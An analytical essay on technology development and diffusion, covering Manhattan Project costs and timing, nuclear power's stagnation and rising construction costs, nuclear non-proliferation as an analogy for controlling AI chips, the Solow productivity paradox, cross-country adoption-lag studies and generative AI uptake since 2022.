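| First self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago | 2 December 1942 | 4 years |
| Work begins on a pilot plutonium plant | February 1943 | 4 years 2 months |
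| First full-size plutonium reactor starts up | September 1944 | 5 years 9 months |
| First bomb test, in New Mexico | 16 July 1945 | 6 years 7 months |

By the time the American government committed to building a bomb, around the end of 1941, physicists had settled most of the basic science. They expected a bomb to work with either uranium-235 or plutonium, a new element that forms in reactors, but they had almost none of either. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate because it behaves almost exactly like the rest.

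Nobody knew which production method would succeed, so the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, tried several at once. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* describes three methods of enriching uranium that ran alongside the work on plutonium. If each of these four methods had an independent 50 percent chance of working in time, the chance of at least one working would be 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent. The project also overlapped steps that engineers normally take in order. Work on the full-size plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, began about six months after work on the pilot plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and before the pilot reactor had run.

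This approach was expensive, and most of the money went on plants. The table uses figures from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

| Spending to the end of 1945 | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly uranium enrichment | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, weapon design | 74 | 4% |
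| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Overhead and heavy water plants | 64 | 3% |

The total of $1.89 billion equals about $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. That was about a third of what the United States spent on tanks during the war, and less than 1 percent of its total war spending. Los Alamos and other research together took only 8 percent of the budget.

Research took a much larger share of the time than of the money. The first four years were spent mostly on research and persuading governments to pay for more of it. The last 31 months were spent building the plants, running them and designing the weapon. Nuclear Secrecy Blog shows that construction took about a year to reach full pace and peaked in early 1944, after which running the plants became the main task. If everything before the Chicago experiment had taken no time, the whole process would have been about 2.5 times faster.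 To make a bomb in 200 days, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario of a twentieth century running ten times faster, workers would also have had to build and run the plants ten times faster.

Some of the later research could not have happened without the plants. In spring 1944, physicists at Los Alamos tested the first samples of plutonium from the pilot reactor and found that it released too many stray neutrons for their planned design, which fired one piece of plutonium at another. They had to switch to a much harder design that used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides.

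German scientists discovered fission and began studying its military uses in 1939, but they had not achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction when the war ended in 1945. Their government never paid for plants on anything like the American scale, though Germany had also driven out many of its best physicists and suffered heavy bombing. Concentrated effort can therefore shorten development a great deal, at least when the basic science is known and a government will pay for several attempts at once.

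### From Obninsk to a shrinking share of electricity

In June 1954, Soviet engineers connected a small reactor at Obninsk, near Moscow, to the electricity grid. In 1956, Britain opened Calder Hall, a much larger station that also made plutonium for weapons. Useful nuclear electricity thus arrived 12 to 14 years after the first chain reaction, compared with 31 months for the bomb.

American utilities ordered many large reactors in the 1960s and early 1970s, and France began an ambitious programme after oil prices rose in 1973. Nuclear power's share of world electricity peaked at 17.5 percent in 1996 and had fallen to 8.8 percent by 2025, according to *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (Green, 2026). Green is a critic of nuclear power and takes these figures from the annual World Nuclear Industry Status Report. But the World Nuclear Association, an industry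 group, reports a similar fall in *Global highlights for 2025*, from around 17 percent in the mid-1990s to 9 percent.

Nuclear power's share of electricity roughly halved between 1996 and 2025 because total electricity supply grew much faster than nuclear output. Reactors generated a record 2,703 terawatt-hours in 2025, but they would have had to generate almost 5,400 to keep their 1996 share.

Outside China, nuclear output fell by 14 percent between 2006 and 2025. According to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua's *Атомного ренесансу не існує є лише Китай та росія* ("There is no nuclear renaissance, only China and Russia"), the world started 104 reactors and closed 106 in those twenty years. China started 53 of them and closed none, so the rest of the world lost a net 55 reactors. According to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026*, 94 percent of the reactors begun in the past decade have Chinese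 or Russian designs.

Some countries have given up nuclear power. The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'* lists Italy in 1990, Kazakhstan in 1999, Lithuania in 2009 and Germany in 2023, followed by Taiwan. The logistic curve used for other technologies can't describe this decline, because it rises to a ceiling and never falls. Nuclear power worked, had government support and supplied more than a sixth of the world's electricity, but its diffusion still stopped in most countries and reversed in some.

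### What happened to construction costs

Construction accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity, according to the Institute for Progress's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). American plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars. Plants begun ten years later cost nine times as much. These are "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if the plant were built in one night.

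Engineers usually expect the opposite, because builders learn from each plant. The standard model is

C(x) = C₁x^(−b)

where x is the total capacity built so far, C₁ is the cost of the first unit and b measures learning. Each doubling of x cuts the cost by a share 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. One industry guideline assumed a rate of 6 percent. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, examined 107 American plants and found a rate of −115 percent, so each doubling multiplied the cost by 2.15. Three doublings would raise costs about tenfold, whereas the guideline predicted a fall of 17 percent.

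Averages over many kinds of plant could hide learning within each design, so Eash-Gates and colleagues looked separately at the four standard designs with the most capacity in the United States. Costs rose in all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

Interest added to the rise in costs. It made up about 35 percent of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65 percent for those begun in the mid-1970s. The total therefore rose from about 1.5 to 2.9 times the overnight cost, which excludes interest, so the final bill would have nearly doubled even if overnight costs had stayed the same.

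French costs rose less, but estimates of the increase differ. *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) found that costs rose by a factor of about 3.5 between the reactors of 1974 and those finished after 1990, even though France had centralised decisions, standard designs and stable rules. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) used newer figures from France's national audit office and concluded that earlier studies had overestimated the rise. A later summary by Escobar Rangel puts it at a factor of about 1.5. The 2012 paper also found that builders learned from repeating a reactor of the same size and type.

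Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that the audit office left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. The omission makes French reactors look cheaper, but it would make the rise in their cost look smaller only if the missing costs fell mainly on the later reactors.

South Korea is the best-known exception to rising nuclear construction costs. Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises a study of 349 reactors in seven countries by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, who found that costs fell continuously only in South Korea. The country started with large imported reactors and developed its own design later, and a single utility designs, builds and runs all its plants. They conclude that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear power.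 Koomey and colleagues reply that the Korean figures come from the utility and that no independent auditor has checked them. They add that costs rose in almost every other country from the 1970s onwards, so one doubtful exception is weak evidence against the general trend.

China is now a second exception. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) compiled Chinese costs from public sources and found that they halved by the early 2000s, then stayed roughly level. The paper attributes this mainly to Chinese factories learning to make parts the country had imported, some for half the price of the foreign version. Stable rules, cheap state loans and steady orders also helped. China usually builds a reactor in five to six years, about half the time France or the United States takes. Construction times are easier to check than costs, so the evidence for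 China's speed is stronger than the evidence for its low costs.

### Regulation, site labour or design changes?

The Institute for Progress attributes much of the rise in American costs to changing safety rules. The number of official guides on acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. The institute cites a 1980 study, which estimated that new regulation between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s had raised plant costs by 176 percent. Many rules applied to half-built plants, so some crews had to tear out finished work while others waited. A site could employ 5,000 workers, which made every interruption expensive. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* criticises supporters of nuclear power who deny that regulation has raised its cost much.

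Koomey and colleagues warn against blaming the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, since 40 percent of American project cancellations came before it. That is a good argument against the accident as the main cause, but a weaker one against regulation, because regulators had been tightening the rules throughout the 1970s and did so again after the accident. Regulation has a harder time explaining the French case, where costs rose despite stable rules.

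Others argue that the added scrutiny improved safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that American reactors with longer licence reviews later had fewer reportable safety events. A 1 percent longer review was associated with 0.4 percent fewer events, which implies about 24 percent fewer for a review twice as long. The study controls for many differences between reactors, but those with longer reviews may still have differed in other ways. Even if longer reviews did improve safety, that doesn't show that every rule was worth its cost, or that regulators had to apply new rules to half-built plants.

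Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to divide the increase among its causes. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of it between 1976 and 1987, with the rest coming from materials, equipment and labour used directly in the plant. They then looked more closely at the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around the reactor. Between 1976 and 2017, roughly 30 percent of its cost increase came from safety oversight that interrupted work on site, and another 30 percent from research and development, mainly design changes. Most of the rest came from other declines in site productivity, such as workers waiting for tools and materials.

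The Institute for Progress cites this study as evidence that regulation caused at least 30 percent of the increase in plant costs between 1976 and 1988. However, the 30 percent applies only to the direct cost of the containment building, which was 3 to 4 percent of total plant costs in 1976 and 1987. The figure probably understates the role of safety in that building's cost, because the researchers counted its thicker steel shell as a design change. The shell had to be five times as thick so that air could cool the reactor without an operator's help.

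*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) divides the blame for overruns among the parties that caused them. It compares two cost models for similar American plants entering service in 1987. The well-run plant took 72 months to build, while the typical one took 98 months and cost much more.

| Who caused the difference | Share of extra cost | Share of delay |
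|---|---|---|
| Designers and managers | 41% | 28% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26% | 19% |
| The regulator | 22% | 13% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11% | 40% |

These shares depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Assuming that the subcontractors had medium rather than medium-high ability would raise their share of the extra cost from 26 to 38 percent. The model also attributes all rework caused by unfinished designs to the regulator. Both plants entered service in the same year under broadly the same rules, so comparing them can't show how much those rules had raised the cost of every plant since the 1960s.

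These studies suggest that regulation was a major cause of the increase in American costs, especially when rules changed during construction, but that poor management and incomplete designs would have made many plants expensive anyway. In the model by Forsyth and colleagues, rework accounts for 48 percent of the extra cost, and finishing the drawings before construction began would avoid some of that rework. But even China, with stable rules and long experience, needs five or six years to build a reactor, and finishing the design instantly would not shorten that by much.

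### Why so few states have the bomb

Nine states have nuclear weapons, 81 years after the first test. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s.

Other countries did not take long to learn how to design a bomb. In the 1960s, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from public information, and they produced a credible design in about three years. But a bomb also needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and for decades only large, expensive plants could make either. Such plants are hard to hide from satellites and inspectors. Centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, later made smaller plants possible, and Iran kept one secret until 2002.

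Many rich countries that could have built nuclear weapons chose not to. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon secret programmes. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. It is uncertain how much proliferation the treaty itself prevented, because states that didn't want weapons had the least reason to refuse to join. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before testing a bomb. South Africa joined in 1991 after dismantling its six bombs.

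Researchers who want to limit the spread of dangerous AI often compare advanced AI chips with nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that both are expensive, can be counted and come from few suppliers. The comparison fails for model weights, the numbers an AI system learns in training, because anyone who obtains them can copy them.

| Barrier to nuclear weapons | Counterpart in AI chips | Counterpart in copied model weights |
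|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Few companies can make the best chips | None, since copies cost almost nothing |
| Visible facilities | Large data centres are hard to hide, but small groups of chips are not | None, since a copy fits on ordinary storage drives |
| Alliances | Allies can supply one another and withhold chips from rivals | Allies can share models, but can't recall a leaked copy |
| Treaties and inspections | Inspectors could count chips | States could ban releases, but inspectors couldn't count copies |

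Chips are also harder to track than uranium because border guards can't find them with radiation detectors. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes both problems and warns that releasing trained weights could undermine hardware controls.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls this the beginning of a non-proliferation system and proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would limit non-members' access to the best chips. Such an agreement could affect even people who have copied a model, because they need chips to run it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise argues that automated AI research would, under most plausible rules, require both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model.

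The same paper proposes protecting algorithms and training data, and cites the American doctrine that information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone produces it. The Livermore experiment suggests that keeping ideas secret may only delay others. Controls on material lasted longer because a bomb still needs kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, however skilled its designer. Better algorithms can reduce the number of chips a given AI system needs, so a limit on chips that works one year may be too loose a few years later.

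## Computers and mobile networks, and the shortening wait for adoption since 1800

Computers spread far more widely than nuclear power stations did, but for decades they seemed to do little for American productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." A productivity boom from about 1995 to 2004 seemed to show that computers did raise productivity, but it faded. The internet and mobile networks reached new countries much sooner after their invention than railways or electricity had.

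### The Solow paradox

*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) gives the figures behind Solow's remark. American output per hour grew by 2.9 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 1.1 percent a year afterwards, while growth in total factor productivity fell from 1.9 to 0.2 percent a year. Griliches, the economist who studied hybrid corn, called the slowdown "a problem, but not a computer problem". Few firms relied heavily on computers in 1973, so computers probably did not cause the slowdown, but it was puzzling that they had not ended it.

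The simplest of the seven explanations that Triplett reviews is that computers were still a small part of the economy. Like early steam engines, they could add little to growth even while their use grew quickly. An input that makes up 1 percent of costs and grows by 20 percent a year adds 0.2 percentage points to growth, which is about what the studies Triplett cites found for computers. Computers accounted for about 14 percent of equipment investment in 1997, but firms replaced them so often that they made up only about 2 percent of the capital stock, or less. Even if they had earned much higher returns than other equipment, they would have added only 0.3 or 0.4 points to growth.

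That arithmetic explains why computers added little to output per hour, but not whether they helped firms use their other inputs more efficiently. Evidence from individual industries suggests that at first they did not. Triplett cites Kevin Stiroh's finding that heavier computer use raised an industry's output per hour but not its total factor productivity. Firms apparently substituted cheap computing for other inputs rather than finding better ways to work.

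Other explanations involve flaws in the statistics. Banks and insurers used computers heavily, and nobody measures their output well. Some economists suspected that official price indexes exaggerated how fast computers were improving, since a computer with ten times the power does not let someone type a letter ten times faster. Triplett replies that the buyer still paid for the extra power, whether or not it was useful.

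People may also have been impressed by the number of new products, when productivity depends on the percentage growth in the range of products. An economy with 1,000 products grows its range by 5 percent if it adds 50 in a year, while one with 10,000 must add 500 to grow at the same rate. Measuring a century of progress by counting inventions has the same problem.

The two remaining explanations lead to opposite predictions about productivity growth. It would stay low if computers were less useful than people thought, as many failed software projects suggested, but would eventually rise if computers resembled electricity, as David argued.

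### The boom and its end

Productivity growth was already rising when Triplett's paper came out. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (Murray, 2018) reports that American businesses increased their output per hour by 3.2 percent a year from 1995 to 2004. Growth then fell to 1.3 percent a year from 2004 to 2015.

Nordhaus (2005), in *The Sources of the Productivity Rebound and the Manufacturing Employment Puzzle*, found that the boom was widespread. About two fifths of it came from "New Economy" industries, broadly those built on information technology. The rest came from other industries, which supports David's view that firms needed time to learn how to use computers. The boom also fits the simpler explanation that computers had finally become a large enough part of the economy to matter.

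The slowdown is harder to explain. Computers may have brought large but one-off improvements, for example in how shops ordered and tracked their stock. Growth would then slow once most firms had made the change, as it did with light bulbs, but the gains would last. Nine years of growth at 3.2 percent instead of 1.3 percent left output per hour about 18 percent higher than it would otherwise have been.

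Part of the computer industry also moved abroad. According to the Cato Institute's account of the slowdown, industries producing information technology made up only 2.5 percent of American output but accounted for most of the growth in total factor productivity since the 1970s. They contributed so much because their own productivity grew so fast. An industry with 2.5 percent of output and productivity growth of 20 percent a year adds half a percentage point to national productivity growth. When such production moves overseas, the country loses that contribution to its growth rate, even though Americans can still buy cheap computers.

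Measurement error explains less of the slowdown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimates imply that official figures understated growth by about 0.3 points a year after 2004, which could account for at most about a sixth of the 1.9-point fall. It would account for less if the figures had also understated growth during the boom. The 2008 financial crisis probably worsened the slowdown but can't have started it, since Sprague (2021), in *The U.S. productivity slowdown*, dates below-average growth from 2005.

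Companies began selling computers in the early 1950s and personal computers in the 1970s, so the boom came more than forty years after the first commercial machines and about twenty years after the personal computer. The longer delay resembles electricity's, but the shorter one may better indicate how long firms took to reorganise around a cheap machine on every desk.

### Inferring when a technology arrived

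The American record covers one rich country that adopted most technologies early. For much of the world, nobody recorded when a technology first came into use. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn inferred these dates from later data on how much each country used each technology. Across 15 technologies and 166 countries, they found that adoption came an average of 45 years after invention.

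The method relies on the shape of the growth in use. On a logarithmic scale, the curves for different countries look much alike, but some lie further to the right because the technology arrived later, and some lie lower because the country uses it less. Leaving out adjustments for national income, the curve is

ln(use) = a + bt + c ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the current year, τ is the year of invention and D is the country's adoption lag. The value of a depends on the country's intensity of use, while b and c are the same for every country. Use therefore grows at a yearly rate of

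b + c/(t − τ − D)

The second term is large just after a technology arrives and then shrinks. If b is 0.02 and c is 1, use grows by about 22 percent a year five years after arrival and by 7 percent a year after twenty years. An economist who sees use growing by 7 percent a year in a country can then infer that the technology arrived there about twenty years earlier.

In the 2008 version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn date the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. These dates are statistical estimates and may differ from the dates of first use. Japanese companies, for example, were already running steamships in the 1870s. Japan's figures fit the curve badly, partly because the Second World War destroyed almost all of its merchant fleet.

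Nearly a third of the estimates in the 2008 version implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention. This can happen when the underlying data are erratic, when they start long after the technology arrived, or when a war or the end of colonial rule disrupts normal growth. Comin and Hobijn discarded these estimates.

They found that the wait between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country was 4.3 years shorter, on average, for technologies invented ten years later. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before the internet. They noted that the trend "cannot go on forever".

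### Arrival and intensity of use

Fink and colleagues extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding electric cars, solar and wind power, and three generations of mobile networks. The 41-year average adoption lag comes from this study. The table below gives some of the individual results, and its last column shows how much the average country in the sample uses the technology once it has arrived, adjusted for income.

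| Technology | Invention date used | Average adoption lag (years) | Intensity of use (advanced economies = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 62 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 | 72 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 76 |
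| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44 |
| 2G mobile networks | 1991 | 8 | 110 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 | 98 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135 |

Countries vary widely around these averages. The quickest tenth adopted electricity within 19 years, while the slowest tenth took 71 years or more. But the technology matters more than the country. Differences between technologies explain 58 percent of the variation in adoption lags when taken alone, and differences between countries explain 28 percent.

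The internet arrived quickly, but the average developing economy still used it less than half as intensively as the advanced economies did. Fink and colleagues report a figure of 53 percent for developing economies, but that average appears to include the advanced economies, which they set at 100. Removing them lowers the figure to about 43 percent.

A shorter wait for new technology has not been enough for poor countries to catch up. Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, compare ships in Britain and Indonesia with personal computers in the United States and Vietnam. The gap in arrival was 131 years for ships and 11 years for computers, but the gap in use, relative to the size of each economy, was about 2.5 times for ships and 5 times for computers.

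Comin and Mestieri (2017), in a later version of the paper, found the same pattern across 25 technologies. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times by 2000. In their model, differences in when countries adopted technologies and how much they used them account for about three quarters of the increase. Slow adoption explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use explains the divergence in the twentieth. The model assumes that these 25 technologies represent all the others, so the exact share is uncertain.

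Fink and colleagues suggest that mobile networks have reversed this pattern, since their estimates for 2G and 4G are above 100. But the figures count people who live within range of a network, whether or not they own a phone. Since coverage can't exceed 100 percent of the population, an intensity of 135 means that coverage is high for the country's income, not that the average country has 35 percent better coverage than rich ones. A poor country with a mast in every town can score higher than a rich one, even if few of its people can afford much data.

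### Extending the trend to 2022

Fink and colleagues also estimated how adoption lags have changed with the date of invention. Their equation for all countries and all periods is

ln D = 4.350 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820)

For a technology invented in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, the right-hand side is 4.350 − 0.0111 × 202, or about 2.11. The lag is therefore e^2.11, or about 8 years. The equation for technologies invented after 1990 is

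ln D = 11.96 − 0.0570 × (year of invention − 1820)

The right-hand side equals 0.45, and the lag is about 1.6 years. The table also includes results from the separate equations for earlier technologies and for richer and poorer countries.

| Technologies used to fit the equation | All countries | Advanced economies | Developing economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented before 1990 | 10.9 years | 11.6 years | 11.9 years |
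| All periods | 8.2 years | 10.0 years | 8.0 years |
| Invented after 1990 | 1.6 years | 1.0 year | 1.7 years |

Neither the 8-year figure nor the 1.6-year figure is a sound forecast. The all-period equations imply that developing economies would get a technology invented in 2022 two years before advanced ones, although richer countries have historically adopted new technologies earlier. Lags fell faster in developing economies because they started out much longer, and the two fitted lines cross for technologies invented around 1980.

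The all-period equation is also far off for technologies used to fit it. It predicts a lag of 18 years for solar power, which took 56, and 14 years for electric cars, which took 37. For the internet it predicts 13 years, about twice the estimated lag. With errors of that size, the lag for a technology invented in 2022 could be anywhere from about 4 to 26 years.

The post-1990 equation implies that lags halve about every 12 years, compared with about every 62 years over the whole period. If that pace continued, a technology invented in 2050 would arrive in the average country within four months. Software can arrive that quickly. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) notes that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release. If arrival means having any users at all, both forecasts for 2022 are therefore too long. Fink and colleagues left generative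 AI out of their estimates because the long-run data do not exist yet.

Adoption lags also leave out diffusion within each country and the payoff delay, which together took almost forty years for electricity in American factories.

### Problems with the recent data

The group of technologies invented after 1990 consists only of 2G, 3G and 4G, each an upgrade to a system that many countries already had. By the time 4G came out, mobile companies had customers, masts and billing systems, and regulators knew how to license them. The average adoption lag for cellphones themselves was 14 years. A new kind of technology might spread as 4G did if it could use existing equipment, but 4G is poor evidence about one that needs new equipment or skills.

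The lags also start at different stages of a technology's development. Fink and colleagues date 2G, 3G and 4G from their public launch, which leaves out the years engineers spent developing them. They date electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973, which includes decades when few companies sold a practical modern model. Electric cars were also on sale around 1900. The lag would be more than a century if counted from then, and almost zero if counted from the first successful modern models.

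The date when records begin may matter even more. The formula uses the logarithm of the time since arrival, which must be positive, so a country's estimated arrival date has to be earlier than its first year of data. For tractors, at least half of the countries have an estimated lag of about 69 years, which puts arrival in 1961. The United Nations' main series of farm statistics also starts that year, so many of these estimates probably reflect when the records start rather than when farmers got tractors. Electric cars show the same pattern. Their data begin in 2010, 37 years after the prototype, and the average lag is 37 years, with hardly any variation between countries.

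Mobile networks may have the same problem:

| Network | Public launch | First year of data | Gap (years) | Median estimated lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2G | 1991 | 2000 | 9 | 9 |
| 3G | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | 7 |
| 4G | 2009 | 2012 | 3 | 3 |

The estimated lags closely follow the gaps between launch and the first year of data. A line fitted to the logarithms of the three gaps has a slope of −0.060, compared with −0.057 in the post-1990 equation, and gives a gap of 1.5 years for a technology invented in 2022. The launch dates and first years of data are therefore enough to produce almost the same forecast. The estimates could still be right, because statisticians may have begun collecting figures sooner for networks that were spreading faster.

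Many estimates also failed the study's own checks. Fink and colleagues kept 57 percent of their 2,233 country-technology combinations, but only 39 percent of those for 2G, 3G and 4G. For 2G, they kept 23 of 110 countries. Their equations also leave out lags of zero or less, because these have no logarithm. This removes 8 of the remaining 98 mobile estimates, including any country where a network seemed to arrive immediately.

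The choice of technologies also tends to make recent lags look short. A technology invented in 2001 can't show a 40-year lag in data that end in 2023. If it has reached only a few countries, it probably won't be in the sample, while a slow technology from 1850 has had time to arrive nearly everywhere. The sample leaves out failures as well, because it consists of technologies that became important. Nuclear power, which reached many countries and then stalled, is not among the 31.

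The main comparison in the study's abstract does not match the study's results. According to the abstract, adoption lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. But the only technologies in the second group are 3G and 4G, whose estimated lags average about 5 years. The average for all the technologies invented since 1950 is about 17 years, so the 15-year figure may cover a different period from the one given.

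A blog post by the same researchers, *Does technology spread faster than ever before?* (2026), states that 4G "spread globally in just 2 years". The figure is an average estimate of when coverage began in 32 countries, which is much less than global spread.

### Evidence that adoption has become faster

Adoption lags have still probably become much shorter since 1800. Comin and Hobijn found the decline before anyone added 2G, 3G and 4G to the data, and it also appears among technologies that have had a century or more to spread. Faulty starting dates could change the size of the decline, but the dates would have to be wrong by many decades to remove the difference between the lags for steamships and personal computers.

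There is also evidence that diffusion within a country can speed up. Christophe Van den Bulte studied 31 electrical household products that went on sale in the United States between 1923 and 1996, in work summarised by Fink and colleagues. In the mid-20th century, a product could take more than a decade to go from limited use to near saturation. By the 1980s that time had roughly halved. Van den Bulte attributed the change to higher incomes, low unemployment, a changing population and the products themselves, some of which could use existing infrastructure.

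More recently, 5G networks covered half of the world's population in under five years. Access again varied widely by region. According to WIPO, 74 percent of Europeans but only 12 percent of Africans had access to 5G in 2023.

Genetically modified crops have spread quickly once approved. WIPO reports that modified cotton took about ten years to reach 80 percent of the relevant cropland in the United States and only five in South Africa, partly because South Africa had simplified its approval process. But it takes about 16.5 years on average to get from the original discovery to an approved crop, as scientists adapt the crop to local soil, climate and pests, and regulators review it.

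## How fast AI itself has been adopted since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By February 2026, half of employed Americans used AI in their work, but only 13 percent used it every day, according to a Gallup poll reported in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). That spring, generative AI, which produces text, code and images, helped with about one working hour in sixteen.

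### People and working hours

The figure for hours comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. The first row of the table is from Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, and the others are from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

| Employed American adults | Second half of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
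|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of working hours in which it helped | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of working hours it saved, by their own estimate | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Dividing the third row by the second gives a rough idea of how much users rely on AI. If those who used it in a given week worked average hours, it helped with about 16 percent of their working time, or roughly six hours in a 40-hour week.

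Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call the adoption of generative AI at work "widespread but shallow". They asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they performed, and which of those they did with AI. In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers used AI, but the share passed 70 percent in only one out of six. AI use did not pass 70 percent for any task, so people who do almost the same work often differ in whether they use AI for it. This may be partly because learning to use AI takes effort at first. Experienced users applied it to more tasks, and workers whose jobs included a task well suited to AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks too. If that explanation is right, workers will use AI for more of their tasks as they gain experience.

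AI companies measure use from their own records instead. The Anthropic Economic Index, for example, sorts conversations with the company's Claude models by work task. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and found that the correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4. Software that classifies a conversation usually doesn't have the user's occupation, so it tends to choose a generic task. It may label a lawyer's work on a contract as editing documents rather than drafting a legal document. It labelled more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, a task that official job descriptions list for only 2.4 percent of workers. Company records also leave out everyone who doesn't use AI, so they can't show what share of workers use it.

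Worldwide, 18.8 percent of people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI tool in the second quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft estimates reported in EFE's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) ("18.8 percent of the working-age population"). That is about a billion people. The share rose one percentage point from the first quarter, less than the 1.5-point rise that Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports for the previous quarter. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3 percent. The United States came 21st with 33.0 percent, according to IT之家's *微软报告* ("Microsoft report", 2026).

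Use of generative AI averaged 28.8 percent in richer countries and 16.2 percent in poorer ones, and the gap widened over the quarter. Generative AI therefore resembles the internet, which reached poor countries quickly, though people there used it much less than people in rich ones.

Microsoft estimates these shares by scaling up anonymised activity on its own platforms to each country's population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* ("Finland trails the Nordic countries in AI use") adds that Microsoft does not yet count some newer AI services, and that including them should raise China's figure in particular. The American figure may also be too low, since about half of people in the Real-Time Population Survey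 already used generative AI outside work in November 2025.

### Why surveys of firms disagree

Estimates of AI adoption by American firms range from 18 to 78 percent. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the surveys behind them. The Census Bureau found that about 18 percent of firms used AI at the end of 2025. A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives found that 78 percent of workers were at firms that used AI, and 54 percent were at firms that used large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

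Both figures could be correct, because they measure different things. Firms with fewer than 50 workers make up 95 percent of American firms but employ only 27 percent of workers, and large firms use AI the most. The 78 percent also includes everyone at a firm that uses AI, even those who never use it themselves.

The wording of the question also affects measured adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". When it began asking about use in any business function, the share of manufacturers answering yes rose from about 5 to 12 percent.

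WAM's *AI adoption accelerates across OECD* (2026) reports that in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 20 percent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, compared with 52 percent of firms with at least 250. Among people aged 16 to 24, 68 percent used generative AI, compared with 14 percent of those aged 55 to 74. In the older group, 43 percent saw no need for it, and 12 percent said they lacked the skills.

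### Compared with computers and the internet

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* calls AI the fastest-spreading technology in history because more than 1.2 billion people used it in less than three years. That figure counts anyone who has ever tried an AI tool, even if they no longer use one.

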